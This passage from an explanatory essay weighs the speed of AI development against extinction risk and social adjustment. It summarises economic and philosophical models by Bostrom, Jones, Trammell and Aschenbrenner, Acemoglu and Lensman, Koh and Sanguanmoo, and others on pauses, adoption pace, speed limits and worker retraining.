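where *m*₀ is the annual death rate before superintelligence and *m*₁ is the rate afterwards. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best delay is zero. Very slow safety progress often favours launching at once, because waiting achieves so little, and very fast progress makes a short wait enough.

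Bostrom sets the annual death rate, *m*₀, at 1/40, or 2.5%, to match an average of 40 remaining years of life. That is more than three times the actual rate of about 0.7%. Because most people die old, far fewer would die during a short delay than the model implies. Using 0.7% in the same formula changes the results substantially. The table assumes that safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year.

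| Risk of extinction if launched now | Best delay, 2.5% dying each year (Bostrom) | Best delay, 0.7% dying each year |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None |
| 20% | 8 months | 12 years |
| 50% | 9 years | 21 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 25 years |

The last column is somewhat too high, especially for the longer delays, because people alive today would die at a higher rate as they aged. Even so, Bostrom's finding that modest delays are usually best depends a lot on a simplifying assumption about when people die.

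In Bostrom's more detailed models, the timing of a pause matters as well as its length. Researchers can learn much more from a finished system than from its predecessors, so he would move quickly until superintelligence is possible and then pause for months or a few years before fully deploying it. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also notes that someone who is 85 or seriously ill has more reason to hurry than a healthy 20-year-old, and that an anti-ageing treatment developed without superintelligence would give everyone more time to wait.

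All of this counts only the interests of people alive today. In a discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader objected that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have risked humanity's survival for tiny chances of immortality. Another pointed out that a patient can refuse surgery. Bostrom replied that he wouldn't endorse this perspective as the whole of ethics, though it might be one part of a more plausible view, and that working out the trade-offs doesn't settle who should decide.

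### If the future is vast

Two decades earlier, Bostrom (2003) had considered the opposite perspective in *Astronomical Waste*. The paper starts from the energy that stars radiate into empty space, which an advanced civilisation could use to support people. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has roughly 10^13 stars. If each could support 10 billion people, every century of delay in settling them loses about 10^23 potential lives, or more than ten trillion a second. If computers could run human minds, the loss would be around 10^29 lives a second.

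Bostrom concludes that a utilitarian should put safety far ahead of speed, even though this argument seems to favour speed overwhelmingly. The argument assumes that it is good to create more happy people and that they matter equally whenever they live. Those assumptions also make extinction far worse than delay. If civilisation could last a billion years, a delay of 10 million years would lose 1% of its future, and an extra percentage point of extinction risk would lose as much in expectation. A one-year delay would therefore be worthwhile if it cut the risk by just one part in a billion. If only present lives count, the cut would have to be 0.7 percentage points, which is about seven million times as large.

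The argument doesn't need his numbers to be accurate, but it does need a long future that people today can affect. It is also a problem for Cowen, who gives future wellbeing the same weight as present wellbeing. If growth eventually reaches physical limits, faster growth now only gets humanity there sooner, while extinction loses everything that would have come afterwards. Faster growth could still be valuable if it made extinction less likely, for instance by shortening a dangerous period.

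*Astronomical Waste* also contains an early version of the 2026 paper's argument. Bostrom noted that someone who cares only about existing people should put more weight on speed, because those people have to live long enough to enjoy the results. The two papers reach such different conclusions mostly because they differ in whose welfare they count.

### Effective accelerationism

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is an online movement whose supporters want technology to advance as fast as possible. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* traces it to May 2022, when someone using the name Beff Jezos announced it on Twitter. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, a statement of the movement's ideas from that July, argues from physics that matter tends to organise itself in ways that capture more energy, and that life, intelligence and capitalism all result from this tendency. The movement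 therefore aims to follow the "will of the universe" by "leaning into the thermodynamic bias towards futures with greater and smarter civilizations".

Cowen wants growth because it is good for people, whereas the founders of e/acc want civilisation to grow for its own sake. They profess "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life", so they could welcome a future in which machines replace humans. The obvious objection is that a physical tendency doesn't give anyone a reason to help it along. One reader of the *Notes* imagined a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because the universe wants to recycle her nutrients.

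The movement also makes a separate, more plausible claim about markets. The *Notes* argues that an economy is too complicated for regulators to predict, so many competing experiments will find better uses for a new technology than a central plan would. This is a good reason to let companies try thousands of different AI products. But experimentation works because the failures disappear and the successes survive, so it doesn't help if a single failure could kill everyone.

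Someone can want faster growth without wanting markets to decide the pace, or the reverse. A government could raise taxes to build data centres and get faster growth with less of a free market. A free market could also produce slower growth, if workers preferred shorter hours or insurers refused to cover risky AI systems. Andreessen holds both views. He writes that "everything good is downstream of growth" and trusts markets to produce it. 404 Media objects that leaving decisions about technology to markets gives venture capitalists like Andreessen more influence than other people. Someone who wanted growth as much as he does could agree, because the objection is to how he would make the choice.

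## Weighing growth against the risk of extinction

A society that slows down gives up income as well as lives, and the two are hard to compare. Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, compares them by asking how many years of consumption people would trade for another year of life. In the model, a society can run an advanced AI for as long as it likes. While the AI runs, consumption per person grows at a rate *g*, and there is a chance *d* each year that everyone dies. The society then switches the AI off and lives forever on the income it has reached.

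### When to stop

After *T* years, consumption has grown from *c*₀ to *c* = *c*₀e^(*gT*), and humanity has survived with probability e^(−*dT*). Let *u*(*c*) be a person's wellbeing at that level of consumption, with death counting as zero. The society wants to maximise e^(−*dT*) × *u*(*c*). Running the AI a little longer raises wellbeing at the rate *g* × *c* × *u*′(*c*), where *u*′(*c*) is the benefit of an extra dollar, but it also puts all of *u*(*c*) at risk at the rate *d*. The society should stop when the gain and the loss are equal, which happens when

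*u*(*c*) / (*c* × *u*′(*c*)) = *g*/*d*.

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), the working paper behind the article, values a typical American life at about $10 million, or $250,000 for each of the 40 years that a 40-year-old might have left. Average consumption is about $40,000, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption. The figure rises as people get richer, because an extra dollar matters less to them and they have more to lose.

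Suppose AI brings 10% growth and a 1% annual chance of extinction. Then *g*/*d* is 10, and society should run the AI until a year of life is worth ten years of consumption, up from six today. If wellbeing rises with the logarithm of consumption, the value of a year of life is 6 + ln(*c*/*c*₀). It reaches ten when the logarithm reaches 4, which requires consumption to grow 55-fold. That takes 40 years, and the chance of extinction over those years is 1 − e^(−0.4), or about one in three.

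The coefficient γ measures how quickly extra money adds less to wellbeing as people get richer. When γ is 1, wellbeing rises with the logarithm of consumption. When γ is 2, wellbeing is 7 − 1/*c*, where *c* is consumption relative to today's American level, so it can never exceed 7. A year of life is then worth 7*c* − 1 years of consumption. That value reaches ten when consumption is only 57% higher than today, after 4.5 years and a 4% chance of extinction. When γ is 3, the society stops after 2.4 years.

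Curvature matters this much because it determines how much better off people can become by getting richer. With logarithmic utility, the gains have no limit. When γ is 2, Americans are already at 6 on a utility scale that ends at 7, so even unlimited wealth would make their lives only a sixth better, and they would be risking extinction to get it.

Jones works through annual risks of 1% and 2%. The same rule gives these results for other values.

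| Annual chance of extinction | Stop after (γ = 1) | Total risk (γ = 1) | Stop after (γ = 2) | Total risk (γ = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 940 years | 61% | 27 years | 3% |
| 0.5% | 140 years | 50% | 11 years | 5% |
| 1% | 40 years | 33% | 4.5 years | 4% |
| 1.5% | 7 years | 10% | 11 months | 1% |
| 2% | At once | 0% | At once | 0% |

If utility is the logarithm of consumption, making AI safer raises the total risk that society should take, because society should then run the AI for much longer. The top row also requires consumption to grow by a factor of about 10^41, which is impossible in any physical economy. Both results are good reasons to distrust the logarithm when the gains are enormous, although it works well enough for ordinary changes in income.

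### Longer lives and infinite wealth

Jones's second model has a single choice between using AI and never using it, and all the danger comes at the start. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table gives the highest risk of extinction worth accepting.

| What AI brings | γ = 1.01 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| 10% growth and half the death rate | 57% | 29.0% | 26.5% |
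| Infinite consumption at once | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| Infinite consumption and half the death rate | 95% | 30.4% | 26.9% |

When γ is 2, infinite consumption raises utility surprisingly little, from 6 to 7. That gain would justify a one-in-seven risk of extinction if utility would otherwise stay at 6 forever. But ordinary growth would bring people close to 7 without the risk, which halves the acceptable risk to one in fourteen. When γ is 1 or less, infinite consumption is worth any risk short of certain extinction, a result that Jones finds unappealing.

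Longer lives change the answer far more. Halving the death rate raises life expectancy in the model from 100 years to 200, and people value the extra century much more than extra wealth. Wellbeing in any one year has a ceiling, which limits how much more money can add, but each extra year of life still adds to the total.

Like Bostrom's 97%, these thresholds compare AI now with no AI ever. Jones acknowledges that a delay for safety research might be better, but leaves it out of the model. Houlden's *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension for EAs* adds the option of a pause. According to an August 2025 correction to the post, some pause is optimal in cases where the original code had missed it.

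### Hurrying through the danger

In Jones's model, a society that switches AI off is perfectly safe. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) rejects this premise because nuclear weapons already exist and engineered pandemics may soon be easy to start. If the chance of catastrophe stayed at 0.1% a year, humanity would have a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years and almost no chance of lasting ten thousand. Stopping technological progress would only postpone the catastrophe, so long-term survival depends on reaching a safer state.

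State risk is the danger from technologies that already exist, while transition risk is the danger of developing new ones. Faster development reduces total state risk if it shortens the time civilisation spends exposed to it. For example, a century of dangerous technology with a 0.1% annual risk carries a 9.5% chance of catastrophe. If civilisation develops twice as fast and gets through this period in 50 years, the chance falls to 4.9%. If there is no safe state to reach, catastrophe eventually happens at any speed.

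This argument alone gives no reason to think that a safer state exists. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's reason is that richer people will pay more for safety. In their main model, the annual risk is proportional to *A*^*a* × *x*^*b*, where *A* is the level of technology and *x* is the share of potential consumption that people keep rather than give up for safety. They assume that *a* is above zero, so better technology is more dangerous if nobody does anything about it. They also assume that *b* is larger than *a*, so people who put all the gains from new technology into safety become safer. In their simulation, *a* is 1 and *b* is 2. If technology doubles while consumption stays the same, *x* halves, and the risk also halves because 2 × (1/2)² = 1/2.

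Early on, people are too poor to give up anything for safety, and risk rises with technology. Later they have plenty to consume and more to lose, so they give up a growing share of consumption for safety, and the risk falls. Economists call this rise and fall a Kuznets curve and have described pollution the same way. Humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if γ is above 1, because otherwise the risk doesn't fall fast enough. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore base their hope on the same curvature that makes Jones's society so cautious.

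In the simulation, the risk is 0.1% a year today and peaks about 25 years from now. Humanity has a 65% chance of surviving in the long run, and jumping ten years ahead in technology would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose several of the numbers to make the curve easy to see, so the direction of the effect is more informative than its size.

The philosopher David Thorstad criticised an earlier version of the model, in which consumption created the risk. According to a summary of his *High Risk, Low Reward*, technology is a more plausible source of the worst dangers. The 2024 model makes risk depend on technology, but its conclusions still rely heavily on the assumption that *b* is larger than *a*. If that assumption is false, no amount of safety spending can save humanity unless consumption falls towards zero, and the speed of growth makes no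 difference.

The case for speed is weaker for transition risk. Suppose the annual risk is proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power *z*. Going twice as fast multiplies the annual risk by 2^*z* but halves the number of years the transition takes, so the total risk is multiplied by 2^(*z* − 1). Speed makes no difference if *z* is 1, but going twice as fast doubles the total risk if *z* is 2. AI development could easily be like this, because a company in a hurry has less time to test one model before it trains the next.

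Jones's first model is the case where *z* is 1. Jones uses it to ask how far a society should go, while Trammell and Aschenbrenner mostly ask how fast it should get there. A society could agree with both by moving quickly through dangerous technologies it can't avoid and refusing to build one it can avoid.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's 2025 revision of *Existential Risk and Growth* concludes that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically positive and may be high. A positive rate can still be slower than the one AI companies would choose, so 2PM's business commentary *Strategy* (2026) overstates the result by treating it as proof that caution should never mean slowing down. The 2024 version explicitly doesn't oppose regulating risky technologies, and growth makes people safer in the model partly because it brings strict regulation sooner.

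### More time for safety work

The case for speed also depends on safety measures advancing along with other technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which safety methods improve over time, regardless of how fast other technology advances. The annual risk after *t* years is *A*/(1 + *t*)², where *A* is the level of technology. If *A* stays at 1, humanity's chance of surviving forever is 37%. If *A* grows like the square root of 1 + *t*, the chance is 14%, and if it grows as fast as 1 + *t*, the chance is zero.

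Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on the dangers of advanced AI, had already given a reason to expect something like this. In a 2013 post, *Do Earths with Slower Economic Growth Have a Better Chance*, he argued that safety research depends on insights that build on one another, while people can put together a dangerous AI from many separate pieces and gain more from raw computing power. A richer world can hire more researchers and buy more computers, which speeds up work that people can divide but does little for research where each insight depends on the last.

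For example, suppose safety requires 20 discoveries, each of which takes a year and depends on the one before it. Suppose also that building dangerous AI takes 30 years at today's budgets, but 15 in a richer economy that spends twice as much. Safety research would then finish ten years before dangerous AI is built in the slower economy, but five years after it in the richer one.

Yudkowsky thought that deliberately slowing the world economy would achieve very little and could be risky. He also thought that growth would be an excellent guide to human welfare if technology were going to advance steadily. He asked whether a conscientious person should take opportunities to speed growth up or avoid them.

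Some of the replies to his post are still good objections. One commenter expected extra wealth to help safety research more than chip research, because in 2013 chip research already had plenty of money and safety research had very little. Others thought people in a stagnant economy would cooperate less and take more technological risks to get growth back. Another commenter listed the claims the argument depends on and put the chance of all of them being true below 1%. Yudkowsky answered that anyone can make an event, even the moon landing, look improbable by breaking it into enough steps.

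His argument applies better to the pace of AI capabilities than to economic growth in general, because slowing the whole economy might barely change what AI companies spend. Extra years would also help less if, as Bostrom thinks, researchers learn much more from a finished system than from its predecessors.

Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models both the danger of waiting and the benefit of more research. In the model, slower progress adds state risk and leaves transition risk unchanged, but safety research reduces both. Gan uses judgments from the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, who put the chance of losing control of AI at 75% if companies go at full speed and about 40% under strict oversight. Gan represents the oversight as a 12-month pause at the start, during which safety research continues. For this pause to lower the risk from 75% to 40%, each month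 of research has to remove 8.3% of all later risk.

In this example, the pause itself carries less than a 2% chance of catastrophe because the early AI isn't very dangerous. Most of the danger comes in the last three months of development. If safety research were half as productive, the same formula would give a total risk of 57%. If it achieved nothing, the pause would slightly raise the total risk, to 76%. Nobody has measured how productive safety research is in these terms.

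### How well anyone knows the risk

Jones describes the annual extinction risks of 1% and 2% as completely made up. If wellbeing rises with the logarithm of consumption, the best choice is to run AI for 40 years at a 1% risk, but never to switch it on at 2%.

Published estimates of the total risk vary even more. Besides the 75% for a full-speed takeoff, Gan cites a forecasting group's 25% for a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and median answers of 5% to 10% in surveys of AI researchers. These figures cover different events and periods, but they can be roughly compared with Jones's thresholds for γ of 2. A risk of 75% is far too high even if AI doubles life expectancy. At 25% or 10%, AI is worth using only if it lengthens lives a great deal. A 5% risk is almost exactly at the threshold for AI that only raises growth to 10%.

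The risk of extinction should count even when its size is uncertain. For a single irreversible decision, only the average estimate matters, so someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 21% should treat it as 11%. Waiting has additional value if people could learn which figure is right before they commit.

### Nobody chooses for the whole world

Both models have one planner who acts for everyone, but people with different levels of consumption would want that planner to make different choices. In Jones's first example, with γ of 2, someone with average American consumption would run the AI for 4.5 years. Someone with half as much would run it for 11 years and accept an 11% chance of extinction, and someone with twice as much would never run it. They can't each get the choice they prefer, because extinction would kill all of them. Deciding whose preferences should count is a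 political question outside the model.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's planner doesn't need to care much about the distant future but does have to spend sensibly on safety, which governments don't seem to be doing. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley that $400 billion of well-chosen spending over a decade would cut the risk of existential catastrophe in that decade from 1.85% to 1.75% or less. That would remove about a twentieth of the risk and use less than a thousandth of the world's consumption over the decade.

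Rivalry could keep the risk high however rich people become. In a forum discussion of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an early version of the model, Shulman objected that fear of being conquered may lead countries to spend on war and dangerous technology at any level of consumption. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that a higher risk of catastrophe does not stop competitors from racing to build advanced AI. If so, growth may never bring the falling half of the Kuznets curve, and faster growth would reduce the total risk only if later technology turned out to be safer by itself.

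### How much the future counts

In Jones's first model, the weight given to future people does not change the acceptable risk. The extra income and the possible loss both last forever, so counting more of the future enlarges them equally. In the second model, when γ is 2 and AI brings infinite consumption, giving the future much more weight lowers the acceptable risk from 7% to 3%. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises it from 30% to 91%.

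The 91% comes from counting every future person's longer life as a benefit of AI and assuming that humanity will never find another way to get it. In the model, a world that rejects AI has a death rate of 1% forever. If people would eventually cure the same diseases without AI, risking extinction would only bring the cures sooner, and 91% would be far too high.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result depends on the future in a different way, because the gain in safety would go to people who live later. Jumping ahead by ten years improves humanity's long-run chances of survival, but it also brings the more dangerous technology forward. In their simulation, the chance of catastrophe over the next ten years would rise from 1.1% to about 1.3%. Someone who cares only about the next decade would accept that added danger in exchange for being about 22% richer.

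A government can spend more on safety without first settling how much future generations count. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, argue that giving those generations enormous weight would justify extreme sacrifices today, which a democratic government can't impose. They find that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more to prevent catastrophes.

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, similarly finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most cases, even with no weight given to future generations. This estimate allows for the possibility that much of the money would achieve little. The exceptions are mainly cases where the risk is low and spending barely reduces it. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each American, more than a year's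 GDP per person. For comparison, the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

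## The case for gradual change

People who want AI to spread gradually usually argue that nobody yet knows how much harm it could do, and that going slowly leaves time to find out. They also argue that workers and governments need time to adjust, even if the technology turns out to be safe. Both arguments apply to fraud and unemployment as well as to extinction.

### Keeping the choice open

Suppose a new technology has a 25% chance of being harmful. If it is safe, it brings society a benefit of 10 in each of two periods. If it is harmful, it does a total of 40 in damage, which nobody can undo once the technology is in full use. Full use from the start is then worth 0.75 × 20 − 0.25 × 40 = 5 on average.

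Society could instead try the technology at a tenth of the scale in the first period and move to full use only if it proves safe. A safe technology then yields a benefit of 1 in the first period and 10 in the second, while a harmful one causes a loss of only 4. The expected value of this plan is 0.75 × 11 − 0.25 × 4 = 7.25.

If society can learn the answer just by waiting, waiting for one period is worth 0.75 × 10 = 7.5, slightly more than the trial. If it learns nothing by waiting, it faces the same risk a period later with half the benefits gone. Full use would then lose 2.5 on average, so society would never adopt the technology, and waiting would be worth nothing.

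Option value is what people gain by keeping a choice open until they know more. Here it is 2.25 for the trial and up to 2.5 for waiting. Option value depends on how much people learn. The trial is better than full use from the start only if it has at least a two-in-three chance of giving a clear answer.

The case for gradual change also depends on whether people can undo their mistakes. If a harmful technology did 20 units of damage in each period, but only while people used it, full use from the start would be worth 10 and the trial only 7.75. A company can withdraw a chatbot that gives bad advice, but it can't recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

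### When no news is good news

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) applies this reasoning to a whole economy. In its model, each industry can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may cause a disaster at some unknown date, and some industries that use it could not then switch back. Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that there won't be one.

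An industry should switch when the extra output it would gain this year is greater than

μ × λ × η × (its loss if it gets stuck),

where μ is the current probability that the technology is dangerous, λ is the annual rate at which the disaster would arrive if so, and η is the chance that the industry can't switch back. The industries that could do the least damage should go first. Adoption should usually start slowly and speed up later, as μ falls.

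In the example, μ starts at 20%, a disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average, and half the industries would get stuck. Damage in each industry would be one to five times its output. If the new technology improves by 2.6% a year and the old one by 2%, full adoption should take about 40 years. By then, μ has fallen to about 3%.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, full adoption should take almost 60 years if the new technology improves by 3.8% a year. They assume that a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, so the damage grows at 3.8% too. At their discount rate of 4% a year, a permanent loss that grows at 2.6% is worth 1/(0.04 − 0.026), or about 71 times its first year's value, while one that grows at 3.8% is worth 500 times. The output lost by waiting a few years is small compared with a permanent loss of that size. Industries where the damage would be smaller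 than the output should instead adopt a faster-growing technology sooner.

The long delays also depend on the assumption that the new technology starts out no more productive than the old one, so an industry has almost nothing to gain by switching early. With growth of 2.6%, even the safest industry would wait about 18 years under the formula. If the new technology started out 20% more productive, the safest industry would switch after about three years and the last after about 35.

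The model also requires the technology to grow more slowly than the discount rate, because otherwise the technology's benefits become infinite. At a discount rate of 4%, the model therefore can't be used to study explosive growth.

Without regulation, firms would adopt AI too early, because they bear only part of the damage it causes. They might also adopt it in the wrong order, with riskier industries going before safer ones. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI-made disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media companies. A single tax on all use of AI would slow adoption in every industry without changing the order. A government could change the order with a "regulatory sandbox", which lets low-risk industries adopt AI freely and makes the others wait until a set date.

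### What only use can teach

In this model, evidence about the danger arrives at the same rate regardless of how many people use the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and compares it with learning from use. In his model of learning from use, the chance of discovering a harm rises in proportion to adoption. The table shows how the prospect of learning changes the best initial pace. In the table, an optimist is someone who would adopt the technology even without learning more about it.

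| How people learn | If they can reverse adoption | If they can't |
|---|---|---|
| From use | Faster | Slower for an optimist, faster or unchanged for a pessimist |
| In the lab | No change | Slower for an optimist, no change for a pessimist |

The case for a small trial is much weaker when learning comes from use, because a smaller trial is less likely to expose harm. In the worked example, suppose a trial at a tenth of full scale has a 10% chance of exposing a harmful technology. If nothing goes wrong, the probability of harm falls only from 25% to 23%, which is still too high to justify full use. The trial is worth 0.5. The best plan is to start at seven eighths of full scale, which is worth 5.16, slightly more than the 5 from full use at once.

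A pessimist, on the other hand, may have a reason to start sooner. If the chance of harm is 40%, full use from the start loses 4 on average, so society should leave the technology alone unless it can run a trial first. A small trial that reliably reveals whether the technology is harmful is worth 5.

Slow adoption can prolong the uncertainty used to justify it. Gans discusses AI in schools, where it could demotivate students by making their work harder to assess, or help them with personalised teaching. Researchers can't learn in a laboratory how millions of students and teachers will adapt to each other over several years, so if every school waits for evidence from the others, none will get it.

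But some of the worst dangers can be found before a model is widely used. Before releasing a model, a company can test whether it helps people make a biological weapon. Waiting for those tests makes sense because the damage would be permanent and the company can learn a lot from them. The argument for learning from use is much stronger for an AI tutor, which a school can stop using. The hardest cases are harms that appear only at scale and are hard to reverse, such as any harm to a generation that grows up with AI companions. Gans suggests preparing ways to limit harms after they appear, which would also make it less important to discover them early.

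### Adaptive speed limits

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a firm that decides in each period how far to scale up a technology and cannot scale it back down. The firm learns by doing, as it scales up, and by waiting. Learning by doing risks locking in something dangerous, while waiting postpones the benefits.

The firm's interests differ from society's because it doesn't bear all the losses from a failure or because it gets a disproportionate share of the gains from a big success. Suppose the firm in the worked example keeps all the benefits but pays for only a quarter of the damage. Full use from the start is worth 0.75 × 20 − 0.25 × 10 = 12.5 to the firm, while the trial is worth only 8. The firm would therefore go straight to full use, although the trial is better for society.

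An adaptive speed limit caps how far the firm may scale up the technology in each period, though the firm can always go slower. The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose if it controlled the technology, given what it knows, and revises the cap as evidence comes in.

Koh and Sanguanmoo's first theorem is that when a regulator doesn't know how the firm learns or exactly how much risk it wants to take, no policy, including a tax, guarantees society a better worst-case result than the cap. If the firm knows only what the regulator knows, the regulator can't do better than choose the path directly, and the cap guarantees a result at least that good. If the firm knows more, it may decide to stay below the cap. Because the firm is more willing to take risks than society is, any news bad enough to make it hold back would also justify holding back from society's point of view.

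Koh and Sanguanmoo's second theorem is about whether the regulator will keep its word. A firm that expects the rules to change may act in ways that influence the new ones. They prove that, among policies with the same worst-case guarantee, the adaptive speed limit is the only one the regulator would never have a reason to replace. The theorem assumes that the technology has a finite number of levels.

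Both theorems assume that the technology is simply good or bad, that the firm knows at least as much as the regulator, and that the regulator wants what society wants and can enforce the cap perfectly. The model has only one firm, so it leaves out the race between AI companies. A guarantee about the worst case doesn't make the policy best on average, and a regulator who understood the firm well might get better results from a tax.

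The theorems don't imply that the limit should be strict now. Koh and Sanguanmoo think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training looks premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and people had learned a great deal from them. They leave open where the limit should be and who should set it. They also show that their results still hold if society can use the extra time to make a dangerous technology safer.

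### When workers have to move

Even safe automation can do more damage if it happens quickly. Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Too fast to adjust*, models an economy in which machines eventually take over 35% of the work, and varies only how long this takes. Workers who lose their jobs need retraining, but the supply of instructors, courses and job counsellors is limited. Retraining takes about a year on average when 1% of the workforce is in the queue, but nearly four years when 10% is, and more people then give up and retire or live on disability benefits.

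On the slower path, adoption rises from 10% to 90% of its final level in 14.6 years, and 8% of displaced workers leave the labour force for good. Levy Yeyati takes the 8% figure from American survey data. On the faster path, the same rise takes 4.4 years, and 26% leave. At its peak, the faster path displaces 8.75% of the workforce a year, more than three times as many people as the system can retrain.

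Firms have little reason to consider this queue. Even on the slower path, when a firm replaces one more worker at the peak, that worker loses the equivalent of 1.22 years of average earnings. The other people who need the same retraining system together lose another 1.29 years' worth, mostly because they wait longer or give up.

The faster path also brings the benefits of AI sooner. In Levy Yeyati's model, the faster path is better overall if AI eventually raises productivity by more than 7.2%. He takes two scenarios from the OECD, 4.1% and 9.4%, so the faster path is better only in the second. If AI raised productivity by 50%, as some of its supporters expect, retraining delays alone would be a poor reason to slow it down. But the model counts a dollar the same whoever receives it, so it can favor the faster path even when a quarter of displaced workers never work again.

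History gives some reason to take these losses seriously. During the British Industrial Revolution, average wages stagnated or fell for at least the last two decades of the 18th century, and some economists think typical workers' living standards did not improve for several more decades. According to *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), workers who lost their jobs in past shocks have consistently suffered large and lasting losses of earnings. By the same paper's argument, if AI instead moved people into better-paid jobs, firms would automate too slowly rather than too fast. But retraining helps only if there are jobs to retrain for. If AI could do those jobs too, slower automation would only delay the loss of wages.

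### Delay or compensation

Beraja and Zorzi (2024), in *Inefficient Automation*, give a reason to slow automation that doesn't depend on wanting a more equal society. A worker whose job disappears may expect to earn well again in a few years and want to borrow until then, but banks usually won't lend much to someone without a job. An extra dollar now is worth far more to this worker than an extra dollar later, but firms ignore the difference when they decide how fast to automate. Slower automation gives workers more income when they need it most. In principle, a government that combined a tax on automation with help for people changing jobs could make displaced workers better off without making anyone else worse off.

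Beraja and Zorzi fit a more detailed model to the American economy, using changes in wages since 1980. Without a policy, automation gets halfway to its final level in 16 years. The best policy extends this to 22 years. That policy taxes automation at about 5% at first, raises the rate to 7% over a decade, and reduces it to roughly zero by year 25.

The policy's overall gain is modest, equivalent to a permanent 0.20% increase in consumption. Workers in automated jobs gain 0.80%, while other workers lose 0.19% and new generations lose 0.08%. This is evidence for slowing automation somewhat while people change jobs, but not for stopping it.

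A government could also let automation go ahead and compensate the people who lose from it. In Beraja and Zorzi's model, it would have to pay the average worker whose job is automated about $20,000 to match the benefit of the tax. Beraja and Zorzi consider this expensive, because the total would be orders of magnitude larger than the budget of the American programme for workers displaced by trade.

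Compensation would look much cheaper relative to the economy if AI raised growth a lot. Suppose half of all Americans received $20,000 each. Averaged over the whole population, that would cost $10,000 per person, or roughly a ninth of a year's GDP. An economy growing at 10% a year could pay for it with little more than one year's growth. The $20,000 figure is based on a slower and milder kind of automation, and AI would probably require larger payments, but delaying rapid growth would also cost more than delaying slow growth.

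Expanding retraining capacity is another alternative to delay. In Levy Yeyati's model, doubling the number of people who can retrain each year means the faster path is justified by a productivity gain of 3.4%, down from 7.2%. AI tutors could provide some of that extra capacity.

Workers promised compensation would have to trust future governments to keep paying it, whereas a slower transition protects their wages immediately. If a government can credibly commit to paying, compensation is probably the better policy for lost income. It does much less for someone who loses a profession they love or lives in a town where most employers have closed.

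### Institutions that can't keep up

Governments also have to adjust, and they can't always do it faster by spending more. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) think advanced AI could produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade. To illustrate, they imagine the changes of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast. Scientists would test the first atomic bomb about 200 days after discovering nuclear fission. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to respond to the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would probably have been very different and much riskier.

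If everything sped up tenfold, including human thought, the same history would happen sooner. The danger is that some things would speed up while others, such as human thought, would not. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this with living through the last century awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. Courts and legislatures also have fixed schedules. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration has to announce meetings of its expert advisers at least 15 days in advance, and its meeting on Pfizer's Covid-19 vaccine took place almost a month after the company announced its trial results.

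AI could also speed up institutions. It could summarise thousands of public comments overnight, compare drafts of a law, or warn a minister about a problem that her officials had missed. Many official delays come from habits that a government could change, and during the pandemic regulators approved vaccines far more quickly than usual. But some delays are useful, because voters need time to find out whether a policy works and people affected by a new rule need a chance to object. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI advisers to help, but think human brains and institutional schedules will still limit how quickly institutions can make good decisions. Some decisions will also come before AI advisers are good enough to trust. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend preparing institutions now, but they don't claim that rapid progress would be worse overall.

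Fast progress could widen gaps in power too. If one company is six months behind another and AI capabilities double every year, the leader's systems are about 1.4 times as capable. If capabilities double every month, the same six-month lag makes the leader's systems 64 times as capable. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) worry about such gaps between countries as well as companies. They also suggest that sudden technological change could give political elites a temporary surge of power, which they could use to capture institutions before anyone had time to respond.

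Such an acceleration had probably not started by September 2026. Cunningham and colleagues measure AI progress with an index that combines scores on many tests. They estimate that each extra point would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive for progress to keep accelerating without more people or computers. Engineers at Anthropic reported that its AI had made them four times as productive. Even if that were true, the gain would be only about 9% per point since early 2025. The gain per point seems to be rising, and the estimate is rough, so governments may not have long to prepare.

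### What rate to want

Nardo (2023), in *Excessive AI growth-rate yields little socio-economic benefit*, made an early argument for slowing AI, proposing that there is a maximum useful speed. Nardo argued that an economy needs five to ten years to absorb a model like GPT-3.5, which powered the first version of ChatGPT. On this view, society would have benefited just as much if OpenAI had released GPT-4 between 2028 and 2033 instead of in 2023.

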